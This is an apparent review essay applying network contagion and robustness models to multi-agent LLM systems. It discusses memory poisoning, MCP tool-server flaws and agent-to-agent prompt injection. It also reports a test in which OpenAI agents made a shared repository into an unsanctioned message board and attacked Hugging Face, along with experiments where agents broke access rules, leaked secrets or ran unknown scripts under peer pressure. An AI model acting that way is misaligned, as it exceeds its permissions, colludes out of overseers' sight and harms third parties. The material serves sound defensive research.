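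These results show that an attacker needs to control only a small part of a store. The attack entered in one session and still worked a hundred sessions later. In the percolation and threshold models, damage depends on the fraction of nodes that are faulty. But in a store that retrieves by similarity, an entry competes only with entries on the same subject, so a thousand harmless notes about travel do not dilute a false one about tax.

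However, the benchmark tested one assistant serving one user, so it does not show spread between agents. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that shared memory is a high-risk surface, which is a broader claim than the experiment tested. The memory linked the assistant's sessions over time. If several agents read the same memory, it would presumably link their sessions too, but the benchmark did not test this.

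Memory systems also differ a good deal in what they store. Mem0 was an exception among the five systems in *MemoryDojo*, storing the poison in only 61% of attempts. One possible reason is that Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session before saving them, which may remove some of the poison along with other detail.

There is less direct evidence about systems with several agents or users. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used hidden instructions to give agents harmful goals and then switched off their memory tool. Some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files instead. The survey also covers MemLeak, a study in which a search of a pooled memory returned other users' entries. Dividing the store by owner was one of the measures that could block this. These results show that a path can exist,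 but not what share of a team a poisoned entry eventually affects, which the spreading models would need.

### When two networks depend on each other

A store or tool can also do harm when it stops working. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues developed the theory closest to this case in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010). It concerns two networks whose nodes need each other to function, such as power stations that rely on computers for control and computers that rely on power stations for electricity.

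Their model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes and independent random wiring. Every node in A depends on one node in B, and that node depends on it in return. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the giant component of its own network. The failure then unfolds in stages:

1. A random fraction 1 − p of the nodes in A fails, and their partners in B fail with them.
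2. The losses cut some further nodes off from the giant component of A. These stop working, and so do their partners in B.
3. The new losses break up B in different places, because its wiring is different. More nodes of B fall outside its giant component and take their partners in A with them.
4. The failure passes back and forth until both networks are stable or nothing is left.

For Erdős–Rényi networks, the result follows from one equation. Let P be the share of nodes still working at the end and ⟨k⟩ the mean degree in each network. A node has no link to the working part of its network with probability e<sup>−⟨k⟩P</sup>. In a single network, a node must survive the initial failure and have at least one such link:

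P = p(1 − e<sup>−⟨k⟩P</sup>)

With two interdependent networks, it needs a link in both:

P = p(1 − e<sup>−⟨k⟩P</sup>)²

The square in the second equation makes the collapse sudden. When P is small, the right-hand side of the first equation is close to p⟨k⟩P, which is proportional to P, so the giant component can shrink smoothly to zero. The right-hand side of the second equation is close to p⟨k⟩²P², which is always less than P when P is small enough, so a small working core cannot sustain itself and the core is either large or absent.

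To keep working, a single network needs the surviving share of its nodes, p, to be above 1/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree. Two interdependent networks need p to be above 2.4554/⟨k⟩. At that threshold, a share of 1.2564/⟨k⟩ of the nodes still works, and below it none do. For a mean degree of 4, the threshold is 0.25 for a single network and about 0.61 for two interdependent ones. At the second threshold, the working share drops from about 0.31 to zero.

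| Nodes that fail at random | Share of all nodes still working, single network | Share still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

When 39% of nodes fail initially, the collapse that follows is hard to recognize early. The share of working nodes falls from 61% after the initial failure to 54%, 45%, 41% and 39% in the next four stages. The losses seem to be ending, but they later speed up until nothing works. Buldyrev and colleagues show that the number of stages grows without limit as a very large network approaches the threshold, so an operator may have time to intervene but little sign that it is necessary.

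Hubs lose their advantage in this model. The earlier network of a million nodes with 10,000 hubs withstood random losses of up to 99%. By the same theory, two such networks that depend on each other collapse at random losses of only about 12%, when the working share drops from 46% to less than 1%. A hub in one network usually depends on an ordinary node in the other and fails whenever that node is cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found the same effect in interdependent power-law networks with a mean degree of 4, which were easier to break by random failure when their degrees were more broadly spread.

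### How far agents and their tools fit

The model assumes that dependence runs both ways. Agents depend on a search service or a database, but the service runs whether or not any agent calls it. When it fails, the agents stop or work badly, and the failure goes no further. For failure to pass back and forth as in the model, the tools must also depend on agents. Examples are a coding agent that maintains the software other agents run on, and a document store that is useful only while agents keep it up to date. Overload can create a weaker form of feedback, because agents that retry failed calls add load to the failing service.

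Buldyrev and colleagues also pair every node with one partner. Agents usually share their tools, so one failure can affect many agents at once without any cascade. Suppose a tool server is down 1% of the time. If each of ten agents has its own server, at least one agent lacks its tool about 10% of the time, but all ten almost never lack their tools at once. If they share a server, each agent still lacks its tool 1% of the time, but all ten lack it together.

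Agents can often do without a tool. A worker that loses its search engine may answer from what its model learned in training, or continue with the parts of the task that need no search. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, in a paper cited by *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), found that weaker coupling between two networks makes their collapse gradual instead of sudden. An abrupt collapse is therefore less likely among agents that depend only partly on their tools. But an answer from training may be wrong, and the error can then spread to other agents.

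An agent also keeps working when it is cut off from most of the others, whereas a node in the model fails. The threshold of 2.4554/⟨k⟩ is therefore not an estimate for any team of agents. But a map of an agent network can still greatly overstate the network's robustness if the agents depend on something the map leaves out.

### Flaws in tool servers

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server sits between agents and a resource such as a database. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* notes that these servers store the credentials that agents use. A flaw in one server can therefore give an attacker the combined access of every agent that uses it.

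In October 2026 several news outlets reported the work of Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher who had tested such systems over the previous five months. According to Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026), he found weaknesses at organisations including JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate and French government bodies. In his demonstrations, an agent that received a malicious instruction passed it on as an ordinary task, and the next agent carried it out because it came from a trusted agent in the same organisation. Each agent worked as designed, so there was no obvious sign of an attack.

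Two vendors' advisories give firmer details. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), published on 31 July, credits Mohiuddin with finding a flaw in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its software for connecting agents to databases. The software did not check where redirects led, so an attacker, or malicious text that an agent had read, could make it contact internal systems. Google rated the severity 8 out of 10. An assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation. Grafana (2026), which makes monitoring software, disclosed a similar flaw in its own MCP server on 15 July, with a severity of 8.6. Someone without a login could obtain the token that the server used to access Grafana. The two scores use different versions of the rating system, so they are not strictly comparable.

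The flaw at Rapid7 was minor, with a severity score of 2.7, and the company fixed it in September. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) also describes a disagreement over how new the problem is. Mohiuddin calls his method "protocol pivoting", while Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec regards it as a kind of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. Vervier's description fits the first step, but the two steps need different fixes. Google's fix restricts the addresses that its server may contact, which doesn't stop an agent from obeying any message another agent sends.

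The advisories show that a compromised agent can use a tool server to reach systems it was never supposed to access. They are weaker evidence that tool servers are hubs in the network sense, because a severity score describes one installation and doesn't measure how many agents depend on it.

Some servers are malicious from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* summarises a survey by Ox Security, which examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, threats that Ox sells protection against. Ox could identify the owner of the source code for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, a large library of JavaScript code.

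Servers that never exchange data can also share a weakness in their code. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reported Ox's claim that a flaw in the protocol itself put 200,000 servers at risk. Anthropic replied that it was not a valid vulnerability. Whoever is right, a widely copied component is a hidden common dependency, much like a shared model provider.

### A message board among isolated agents

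The largest documented case of a shared service linking agents was accidental. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several of its models under reduced safeguards. It started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment and supposed to work alone, so the intended network had no links between agents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with a researcher from Redwood Research.

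However, all of them could install software from the same internal repository, which did not keep its users' activity separate. Some agents noticed traces of others there, and on 8 July one began using the repository as a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

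One overlooked service thus put up to 719,400 pairs of agents within two steps of each other. Only a few per cent of the agents in the test joined the board, but those that did could use everything left there. The board also connected agents that joined at different times. Those that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July found a board that was already days old. Another agent, which arrived ten hours after the first message, received a file of findings from the founder and later directed much of the work.

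That agent also became a hub. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it, often through intermediaries. Another board had appeared about five hours before this one but attracted far less use, whereas simple preferential attachment would predict that the oldest board becomes the hub.

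The figures have limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI confined METR and Redwood to the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and missed a small part of the communication. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also states that the company's models communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the safeguards in the company's public products would have identified the incident as unsafe.

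The 700 does not measure the size of a contagion, because many of the agents had reason to look for a way to cheat before they read a single message. An error in the test had given them tasks that were impossible to complete. The agents also ran on a small number of models from one company. In the terms of the threshold model, the outbreak had many starting points. The board let agents with the same problem find each other and divide the work, and METR concludes that together they achieved things that none could have done alone. The message counts do not show how many agents joined the attack because of what others had posted.

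## Do language-model agents behave as the spreading models assume?

The simple contagion model assumes constant rates of adoption and correction, and the threshold model assumes a fixed tipping point for each agent. Both usually treat agents as independent of one another, and both assume that the fault stays the same as it spreads. Measuring how much agents influence one another requires controlling what each agent reads. Several groups did this in experiments in 2025 and 2026, and their results test these assumptions.

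### Rates fitted to five agents

Xie and colleagues estimated the adoption probability β and the correction rate δ from teams of five agents that exchanged messages for five rounds. They planted a meaningless random codeword and counted an agent as a carrier if its output contained the exact codeword. They ran 20 trials for each of four layouts, then searched for the values of β and δ that brought the model closest to the observed share of carriers.

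| Layout | Agents that each agent reads, on average | β | δ | Typical error of the fit | Carriers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 3 points | 92% |
| Chain with some reverse links | 0.8–1.6 | 0.85 | 0.020 | 7 points | 82% |
| Star | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0 | 3 points | 100% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 points | 98% |

The root-mean-square error is small, but the test was easy to pass because the model had two adjustable rates and only four data points per layout. The fit also gave every agent the same initial chance of carrying the codeword, which discards the information about where the codeword started. The model can reproduce the overall curve, but these results don't show that it predicts which agent adopts a fault and when.

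A bigger problem is that β falls from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the mesh. In the model, the matrix of links describes the layout and β describes how easily an agent gives in, so β should be about the same in every layout. Applying the chain's β to the mesh would predict that one faulty agent misleads, on average, 3.7 of its four neighbours in the first round, while the mesh's own β predicts 1.5.

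The fitted β is lower when each agent reads messages from more agents, perhaps because each message then has less influence. If a message's influence were inversely proportional to the number of messages, the mesh's β would be 0.23. The fitted value is higher than that but lower than it would be if the number of messages made no difference. This explanation is only a guess, because the evidence is limited to four layouts and one small experiment.

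Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs of their attacks on six agent frameworks, in which the fault was a false claim with a practical purpose. The fit was much looser for five of the frameworks, with typical errors of 15 to 22 points, while the sixth had a typical error of 1 point. The adoption probability β also differed between frameworks with the same layout. It was 0.22 and 0.47 in the two stars, and 0.59 and 0.99 in the two chains. A value of β measured in one system is therefore a poor guide to another, even one with the same layout.

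### A chain that the criterion calls safe

The spectral criterion, βρ(A) > δ, never predicts growth in a layout without loops, because ρ(A) is then 0. The chain in the codeword experiment had no loops, since its four links each ran from one agent to the next. The criterion implies that the codeword should have faded by about 0.5% per round, but it ended up in 92% of the agents' outputs.

The criterion is right about the very long run. The first agent in a chain receives nothing from the others, so it cannot recover the codeword after dropping it. The second agent then has no source either, and eventually the whole chain loses the codeword. But with a δ of 0.005, the first agent keeps the codeword for 200 rounds on average, and the experiment lasted only five rounds.

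For a pipeline, the more useful question is whether a fault reaches the last agent before the task ends. If each agent has one chance to pass the fault on, the fault crosses four links with probability β⁴, which is 72% for β = 0.92 and 6% for β = 0.5. This probability does not depend on ρ(A).

Adding a single reverse link to the chain can flip the criterion's prediction. The link creates a loop and raises ρ(A) from 0 to at least 1, which makes βρ(A) more than 40 times as large as δ. In the layout with reverse links, each neighbouring pair had a 30% chance of gaining one, and there was a 76% chance that at least one pair would. Yet the codeword reached fewer agents in this layout than in the plain chain. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

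These results depend on the low correction rate. The codeword itself could be one reason the rate is low, since an agent has no grounds for rejecting a meaningless string. But the fits to real attacks also gave a δ between 0 and 0.02. A separate fit to two of the same frameworks, run without any defence, gave 0.08 and 0.10, so the data do not determine the rate precisely. Even at 0.10, an agent would hold a false claim for ten rounds on average, which is longer than many tasks last.

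The correction rate may also fall as work proceeds, because later work builds on the mistake. When Xie and colleagues corrected an error at the second, fourth or sixth step of a task, the agents had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work containing it, respectively. A later correction therefore has more to undo, but this doesn't show that agents resist it more, since faulty work would accumulate over time anyway.

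### What happens when teammates change their minds

The two families of models differ most in how an agent responds to several faulty neighbours. The security company Check Point tested this in a study published in October 2026, which its engineer Laurmaa describes in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. An agent on a finance team had to complete a report, but it had instructions not to open the folder that held the file it needed. It could obey only by reporting the obstacle and asking for help.

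Ten teammates posted updates on a common board, which the agent saw before each action. Only the agent under test was a language model. The researchers wrote the teammates' messages in advance, which let them repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. In the main experiment, teammates first promised to respect the rule, and some later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file.

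| Teammates who reversed their position | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 8 | 98% |

In a simple contagion, each reversal would have the same independent chance of persuading the agent. On that assumption, the first four reversals imply a chance of about 17% each, and eight would produce violations in 88% of runs. The observed 98% requires a chance of about 47% for each of the last four. Later reversals therefore had more effect than earlier ones, as expected under reinforcement from several neighbours.

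A single fixed threshold does not fit either, because the rate would jump at one point, but the results are consistent with thresholds that vary from run to run. About 30% of runs would reach their threshold at one to four reversals and another 24% at five to eight. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents in a network also changed their beliefs along an S-shaped curve as more neighbours disagreed. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) attributes such a finding to Mehdizadeh and Hilbert. The threshold model therefore describes these responses better, provided that thresholds differ.

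Neither model includes two other features of Check Point's results. The agent broke the rule in 44% of runs without seeing any teammate do so, because the task itself gave it a motive. Attempts to persuade it to break the rule also backfired, whereas in both models an additional faulty neighbour can be harmless but can never make an agent safer. In one series, the rate of rule-breaking fell from a baseline of 33% to 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, to 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the costs, and to 17% when one asked the agent to return a favour.

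The test measured how one agent responds, not a cascade. But in a follow-up, messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones. In a team of eleven such agents, about five would break the rule without seeing another agent do so. The curve suggests that at least three quarters of the remaining agents would also break the rule if they saw those five abandon an earlier promise.

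These percentages come from a test of a single model in a single controlled scenario, as @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた* points out. The researchers had adjusted the scenario so that the agent would start out undecided, when outside influence can have the most effect. Check Point also sells a product for blocking this kind of behaviour.

The agents' own accounts cannot replace such tests. After at least one teammate had reversed, the agent broke the rule more than 400 times and never named a teammate as a reason. In about 90% of cases, it gave no explanation. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, one agent did write that its peers were already doing it. Counting such remarks would probably greatly underestimate peer influence.

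### Who sends the message

Both models can be extended so that some links carry more influence than others. That requires knowing what makes a message influential, and experiments on this have produced conflicting results.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) retested agents on questions they had already answered correctly, after showing them a majority of peers who all gave the same wrong answer. How often an agent switched depended on whether the majority had a safety credential, and sometimes on whether the agent had one. When the majority had the credential, the agent often switched whether or not it had one too. Adding an ally who disagreed with the majority but had no credential raised the switching rate by a further 12 points, while an ally with a credential made no significant difference. In the threshold model, by contrast, sound neighbours protect an agent because they dilute the faulty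 ones.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) presented agents running on eight models with a norm and varied the authority behind it. Conformity was 80% to 88% at every level and did not rise steadily with authority. A casual remark by a few people had about as much effect as an order from senior management. Differences between models and between subjects were significant, however.

The effects of several pressures on an agent do not simply add up. A Korean news report by 송 (2026), *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개*, describes an experiment by researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere, with six recent models and 3,360 tasks. Agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of cases when nothing encouraged them to. The researchers then added a colleague's bad advice, memories of earlier rule-breaking and pressure from a superior.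 The rate rose to 60.1% with two of these and was 50.3% with all three, whereas in a simple contagion a third source of exposure could only have raised the rate.

The model an agent runs on can matter more than any of this. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports a test by the company AE Studio, in which coding agents had to repair a service while guarding a secret token. A forum of 24 other agents offered the solution in exchange for the token and asked each agent to run an unknown script. In 181 trials, 15% of runs leaked the token and 24% ran the script, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. Cheaper models accounted for most of the leaks, while one model, GPT-6.1-Sol, refused every request in 50 trials, which is still compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 6%. Because the models differed so much, an average over all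 of them would not describe any one of them well.

### Herding on a running count

Agents often learn what others have done from a total, such as the number of downloads or votes, instead of from individual messages. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with a version of the Music Lab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts had run on people. Watts also proposed the threshold model.

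Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The agents acted one after another and could not talk to each other. For each of 13 models, there was one population of 1,440 agents who had no information about one another. In sixteen more populations of 720 agents each, the agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and in eight of these the list also put the most popular songs first. The counts started at zero, so any difference between these populations arose from early choices that later agents amplified.

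Showing agents the counts moved their recommendations away from those of the independent agents in all 13 models. The average shift was about nine times as large as among the people in the original experiment when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when the most popular came first. When songs were sorted by popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did in every model.

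People also corrected themselves more reliably than the agents. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, participants' song choices matched the independent ranking better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the agents, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change was about zero when popular songs came first. This agrees with the low correction rates that Xie and colleagues found, although a longer run might have shown some recovery.

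The evidence that agents herd is stronger than the evidence that they herd more than people do. The people listened to songs and chose which to download, while the agents read lyrics and had to recommend exactly four songs, so Hashemi and colleagues call for a matching experiment with people. Letting agents choose 12 songs instead of four weakened the herding. Models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level in the sorted worlds. The average over 13 models, some of them small, therefore probably overstates how strongly the best models of late 2026 would herd on this task. However, populations of agents that herded less did not always correct themselves.

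### Agents that make the same mistakes

The formula for simple contagion multiplies the probabilities that each neighbour fails to convince an agent, which is valid only if the neighbours succeed or fail independently. Calculations that place the initial faults at random similarly assume that the faults are independent. Neither assumption holds when agents run on the same model, because whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others.

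Suppose an orchestrator sends the same false claim to ten workers, each of which has a 20% chance of believing it. On average two believe it, whether or not they respond independently. The chance that all ten believe it is about one in ten million if they respond independently and one in five if they always respond alike. The spreading equations track the average, so they don't capture this difference.

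The same problem undermines the threshold model's protection against scattered faults. In the earlier network with five links per agent and a threshold of 0.25, random initial faults bring down the whole network only if they affect more than about 5.1% of agents. Suppose there are 10,000 agents, and each misreads 2% of the documents it receives. If the mistakes are independent, a document produces about 200 faulty agents and the network is safe. If instead one document in twenty misleads 40% of agents and the rest mislead none, the average error rate is still 2%, but each misleading document produces 4,000 faulty agents and brings down the whole network.

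Reid and colleagues named this danger monoculture collapse in 2025, when there was still little evidence for it among agents. Measurements of model errors have since made it more plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their developers and architectures differed.

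Using several models is therefore only a partial remedy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right. A majority vote of 15 independent models, each right 80% of the time, would be right on more than 99% of questions.

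Correlation also limits what averaging can achieve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.77. Among human forecasters, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts leaves a share

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

of the variance of a single forecaster's error. For three forecasters and an r of 0.77, 85% of it remains. For three people with an r of 0.2, 47% remains. Even an unlimited number of models with an r of 0.77 would never remove more than 23% of the variance.

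Hierarchical teams of agents have an advantage because they compare answers, but the comparison catches fewer errors when the agents make the same mistakes. An orchestrator that judges the answers itself may also approve mistakes that it would have made. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* adds that an operator who treats agreement as a sign of reliability cannot tell whether the agents agree on a right answer or a wrong one.

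These studies measured answers to questions, not whether agents believe the same message from a colleague. Similarity can also protect a network, because a population built entirely on a model that reliably refuses a request will resist it everywhere. Watts found that a single fault generally spreads more easily when thresholds vary. Mixing models reduces the risk that all agents fail together, but it may add a few weak members that let a fault in.

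### Claims that change and attackers who adapt

The codeword experiment counted an agent as a carrier only if it copied the codeword exactly, so changing a single letter from upper to lower case was enough to exclude it. Agents rarely repeat a claim that precisely, because they summarise and combine what they read. The model uses a single β, which assumes that these changes don't affect how convincing the claim is.

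Wording can strongly affect whether a claim spreads. In the two mesh frameworks that Xie and colleagues attacked, the bare false claim ended up in the final product in at most 5% of runs, compared with 95% to 100% when the attacker presented it as company policy or as already verified. An agent that drops a "possibly" from a summary could also make a claim more persuasive to the next reader. If a claim has a 20% chance of crossing each of four links, it reaches the end 0.16% of the time. If restatement raises the chance by 20 points at each link, from 20% at the first to 80% at the fourth, the claim reaches the end 3.8% of the time, or 24 times as often. Restatement could equally weaken a claim, and the experiments do not show which happens more often.

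Xie and colleagues tested an attacker who inserted one message at the start and never reacted to what followed, and they acknowledge that their study leaves out attackers who adapt to the agents' responses. Check Point's results suggest what such an attacker might gain. When teammates argued for breaking the rule from the start, the agent became more careful. An attacker who controlled several teammates and saw this could instead have them promise to obey and then reverse, which succeeded in 74% of runs with four teammates. The success rate of one fixed message is therefore a lower limit for an attacker who can try several.

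## Should designers protect hubs, duplicate them or cut links?

Before any fault appears, a designer can protect a network's hubs, add substitutes for them or remove links. These remedies address different kinds of failure, and some make other kinds worse.

### Protecting the most connected nodes

In the study of epidemics, an immune node can neither catch an infection nor pass it on. The simplest policy is to immunise nodes at random. If a share g of the nodes is immune, the infectiousness λ (the ratio β/δ in the simple contagion model) falls in effect to λ(1 − g). The infection dies out once this value is below the epidemic threshold of 1/κ, so the share that must be immune is

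g<sub>c</sub> = 1 − 1/(λκ)

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani pointed out in *Immunization of complex networks* (2002) that this share approaches 100% in large scale-free networks, where κ has no upper bound. They compared two simulated networks with a mean degree of 6 and a λ of 0.25. In one, all nodes had similar degrees, and the infection died out when about 38.5% of them were immune, whether those were random nodes or the best connected. The other had grown by preferential attachment. Random immunisation would have had to cover almost all of it, but immunising the best-connected 16% was enough. Their approximate formula gives 7% for this case, so it is only a rough guide.

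In a test on a map of the Internet with 6,313 nodes, immunising a random 25% of the nodes cut the share of infected nodes by less than half, while immunising a very small share of the best-connected nodes removed the infection.

Targeting hubs requires a map of the whole network, which an operator may not have. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposes acquaintance immunisation, which needs no such map. The operator picks a random node, then immunises one of its neighbours, also chosen at random. This tends to reach hubs because they are neighbours of more nodes. In scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, the method requires immunising about 25% of the nodes, against nearly 100% for random immunisation. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) puts the figure at 20–25%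 and confirms that full targeting is more efficient.

The difference is larger in the earlier network of a million nodes, where 1% of the nodes are hubs with 202 links each and the rest have 2. About half of the names that nodes give are those of hubs. The published equations give the following shares for stopping a fault, however infectious it is.

| Nodes that become immune | Share of the network |
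|---|---|
| Random nodes | 99% |
| Neighbours that random nodes name | 6% |
| The best-connected nodes | 1% |

An operator of a population of agents could pick agents at random, look up who sent one message that each recently read, and protect those senders. This needs only a sample of the message logs. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham also expected less manipulation than when hubs are targeted directly, because no node reports on its own importance.

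The number of links is not always the best criterion for choosing which nodes to immunise, as the earlier example of a relay between two groups showed. The review by Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describes betweenness as one of the most effective criteria, especially if the operator recalculates it after each immunisation. A strategy that aims to split the network into pieces of roughly equal size needs far fewer immune nodes than immunising by betweenness.

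Protection can also be partial. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani worked out a scheme in which a node with k links is immune with probability 1 − 1/(λk). When λ is 0.25, nodes with up to four links need no protection, but half of those with eight links and 90% of those with 40 do. A designer with a limited budget for checking messages could divide it in a similar way.

### What immunity means for an orchestrator

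No vaccine makes a language model reject every false claim, so immunity is a matter of degree. The model of Niu and colleagues breaks it into parts. An agent may already hold verified information that contradicts the claim. If it does not, it may reject the claim before repeating it. If it repeats the claim, it may correct itself later, which shortens the time in which it misleads others. Let q be the chance that an exposure turns an agent into a new source of the claim, and let τ be the total exposure that a faulty agent passes along each link before it corrects itself. A fault grows at first if

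qτρ(A) > 1

Here q is the chance that the agent holds no verified information, multiplied by the chance that it then accepts the claim. If each agent has such information half the time and otherwise rejects two claims out of three, q is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The true value is higher if claims that get past one check also tend to get past the other.

In the same model, the growth factor in a star is proportional to the square root of the product of the orchestrator's q and the workers' q. Halving the orchestrator's q therefore slows the spread as much as halving every worker's q.

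Designers can start by checking what enters the orchestrator's context, for example by testing a worker's code or comparing a figure with its source. They also need to check the orchestrator's outputs, because its own errors reach every worker. An inspector like the one Huang and colleagues tested could do this, although it would then be a hub itself.

Narrow permissions limit the damage when both checks fail. An orchestrator that can assign tasks but cannot read passwords or delete data is less useful to an attacker. According to *Illusion* (2026), attackers can infer a team's layout from its outputs and then target agents that have many privileges or combine the others' work. The paper proposes disguising the layout, which may slow an attacker but doesn't prevent accidents. Even with a disguised layout, anyone can guess that a team with an orchestrator depends on it.

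*BlindGuard* describes a case in which blocking the central agent stopped an attack from spreading. The detector wrongly identified this harmless agent as compromised and cut off its outgoing messages. The attack had come from a worker, and it could no longer reach the other workers because they had no links to each other. The block would also have stopped the central agent's legitimate instructions.

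### Rewiring the network around its hubs

The hubs of a network matter less if the other nodes can reach each other without them. Schneider, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *Mitigation of Malicious Attacks on Networks*, looked for ways to achieve this without adding links. They argued that the percolation threshold is a poor target, because a network can suffer great damage before it finally breaks up. Their measure follows the whole attack:

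R = (1/N) Σ s(Q)

The attacker removes the most connected remaining node at each step, and s(Q) is the share of all nodes in the largest connected piece after Q removals. The sum runs from Q = 1 to N, the number of nodes. For large networks, R ranges from almost 0 for a star to 0.5 for a mesh. With eleven agents, R is 0.08 for the star, 0.12 for the hierarchy described earlier and 0.45 for the mesh.

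Their method picks two links at random and swaps their ends, so that links from i to j and k to l become links from i to k and j to l. It keeps the swap if R rises and otherwise reverses it. Every node keeps its number of links. For real infrastructure, they also required that total cable length not increase.

In tests, changing about 5% of the links raised R by 45% for the European power grid, with 1,254 generators, and by 55% for a network of 1,098 Internet service providers. The percolation threshold hardly moved, so the gain came from keeping more of the network connected before the collapse.

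The optimised networks resembled an onion, with a core of the best-connected nodes surrounded by rings of nodes with fewer and fewer links. Almost any two nodes with the same number of links could reach each other without passing through a better-connected one. An attacker who removes the core therefore leaves the outer rings connected, though with slightly longer paths. *Onion structure and network robustness* (2011) found a much faster way to build networks that are almost as robust.

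This method cannot improve a star, because every link ends at the orchestrator and any swap would connect the orchestrator to itself. The designer has to add links. In a team of one orchestrator and ten workers, ten more links can join the workers in a ring. The team then has 20 links, compared with 55 in a mesh, and losing the orchestrator leaves all ten workers connected.

But the ring also lets false claims bypass the orchestrator. It raises the spectral radius from 3.2 to 4.3, so a fault can be about a quarter less infectious and still grow. According to *Robustness and Assortativity for Diffusion-like Processes in Scale-free Networks* (2011), infections in large networks also spread more easily when hubs link to other hubs, as they do in the core of an onion-like network. Immunising the hubs reduces this weakness, so rewiring and protection work better together.

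An onion layout also protects only against the loss of nodes. Zeng and Liu (2012), in *Enhancing network robustness for malicious attacks*, showed that making a network more robust to lost nodes does not necessarily make it more robust to lost links, and that the best layouts for the two are entirely different. A network of agents can lose a link without losing a node, for example when one agent's access to a shared folder expires.

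### A second orchestrator

Designers can protect against the loss of an orchestrator more directly by keeping another one ready. If an orchestrator crashes in 5% of tasks and a standby crashes independently just as often, both are down in 0.25% of tasks. The standby needs enough spare capacity for the extra work, as the earlier example of two orchestrators showed, and a record of what the first one was doing.

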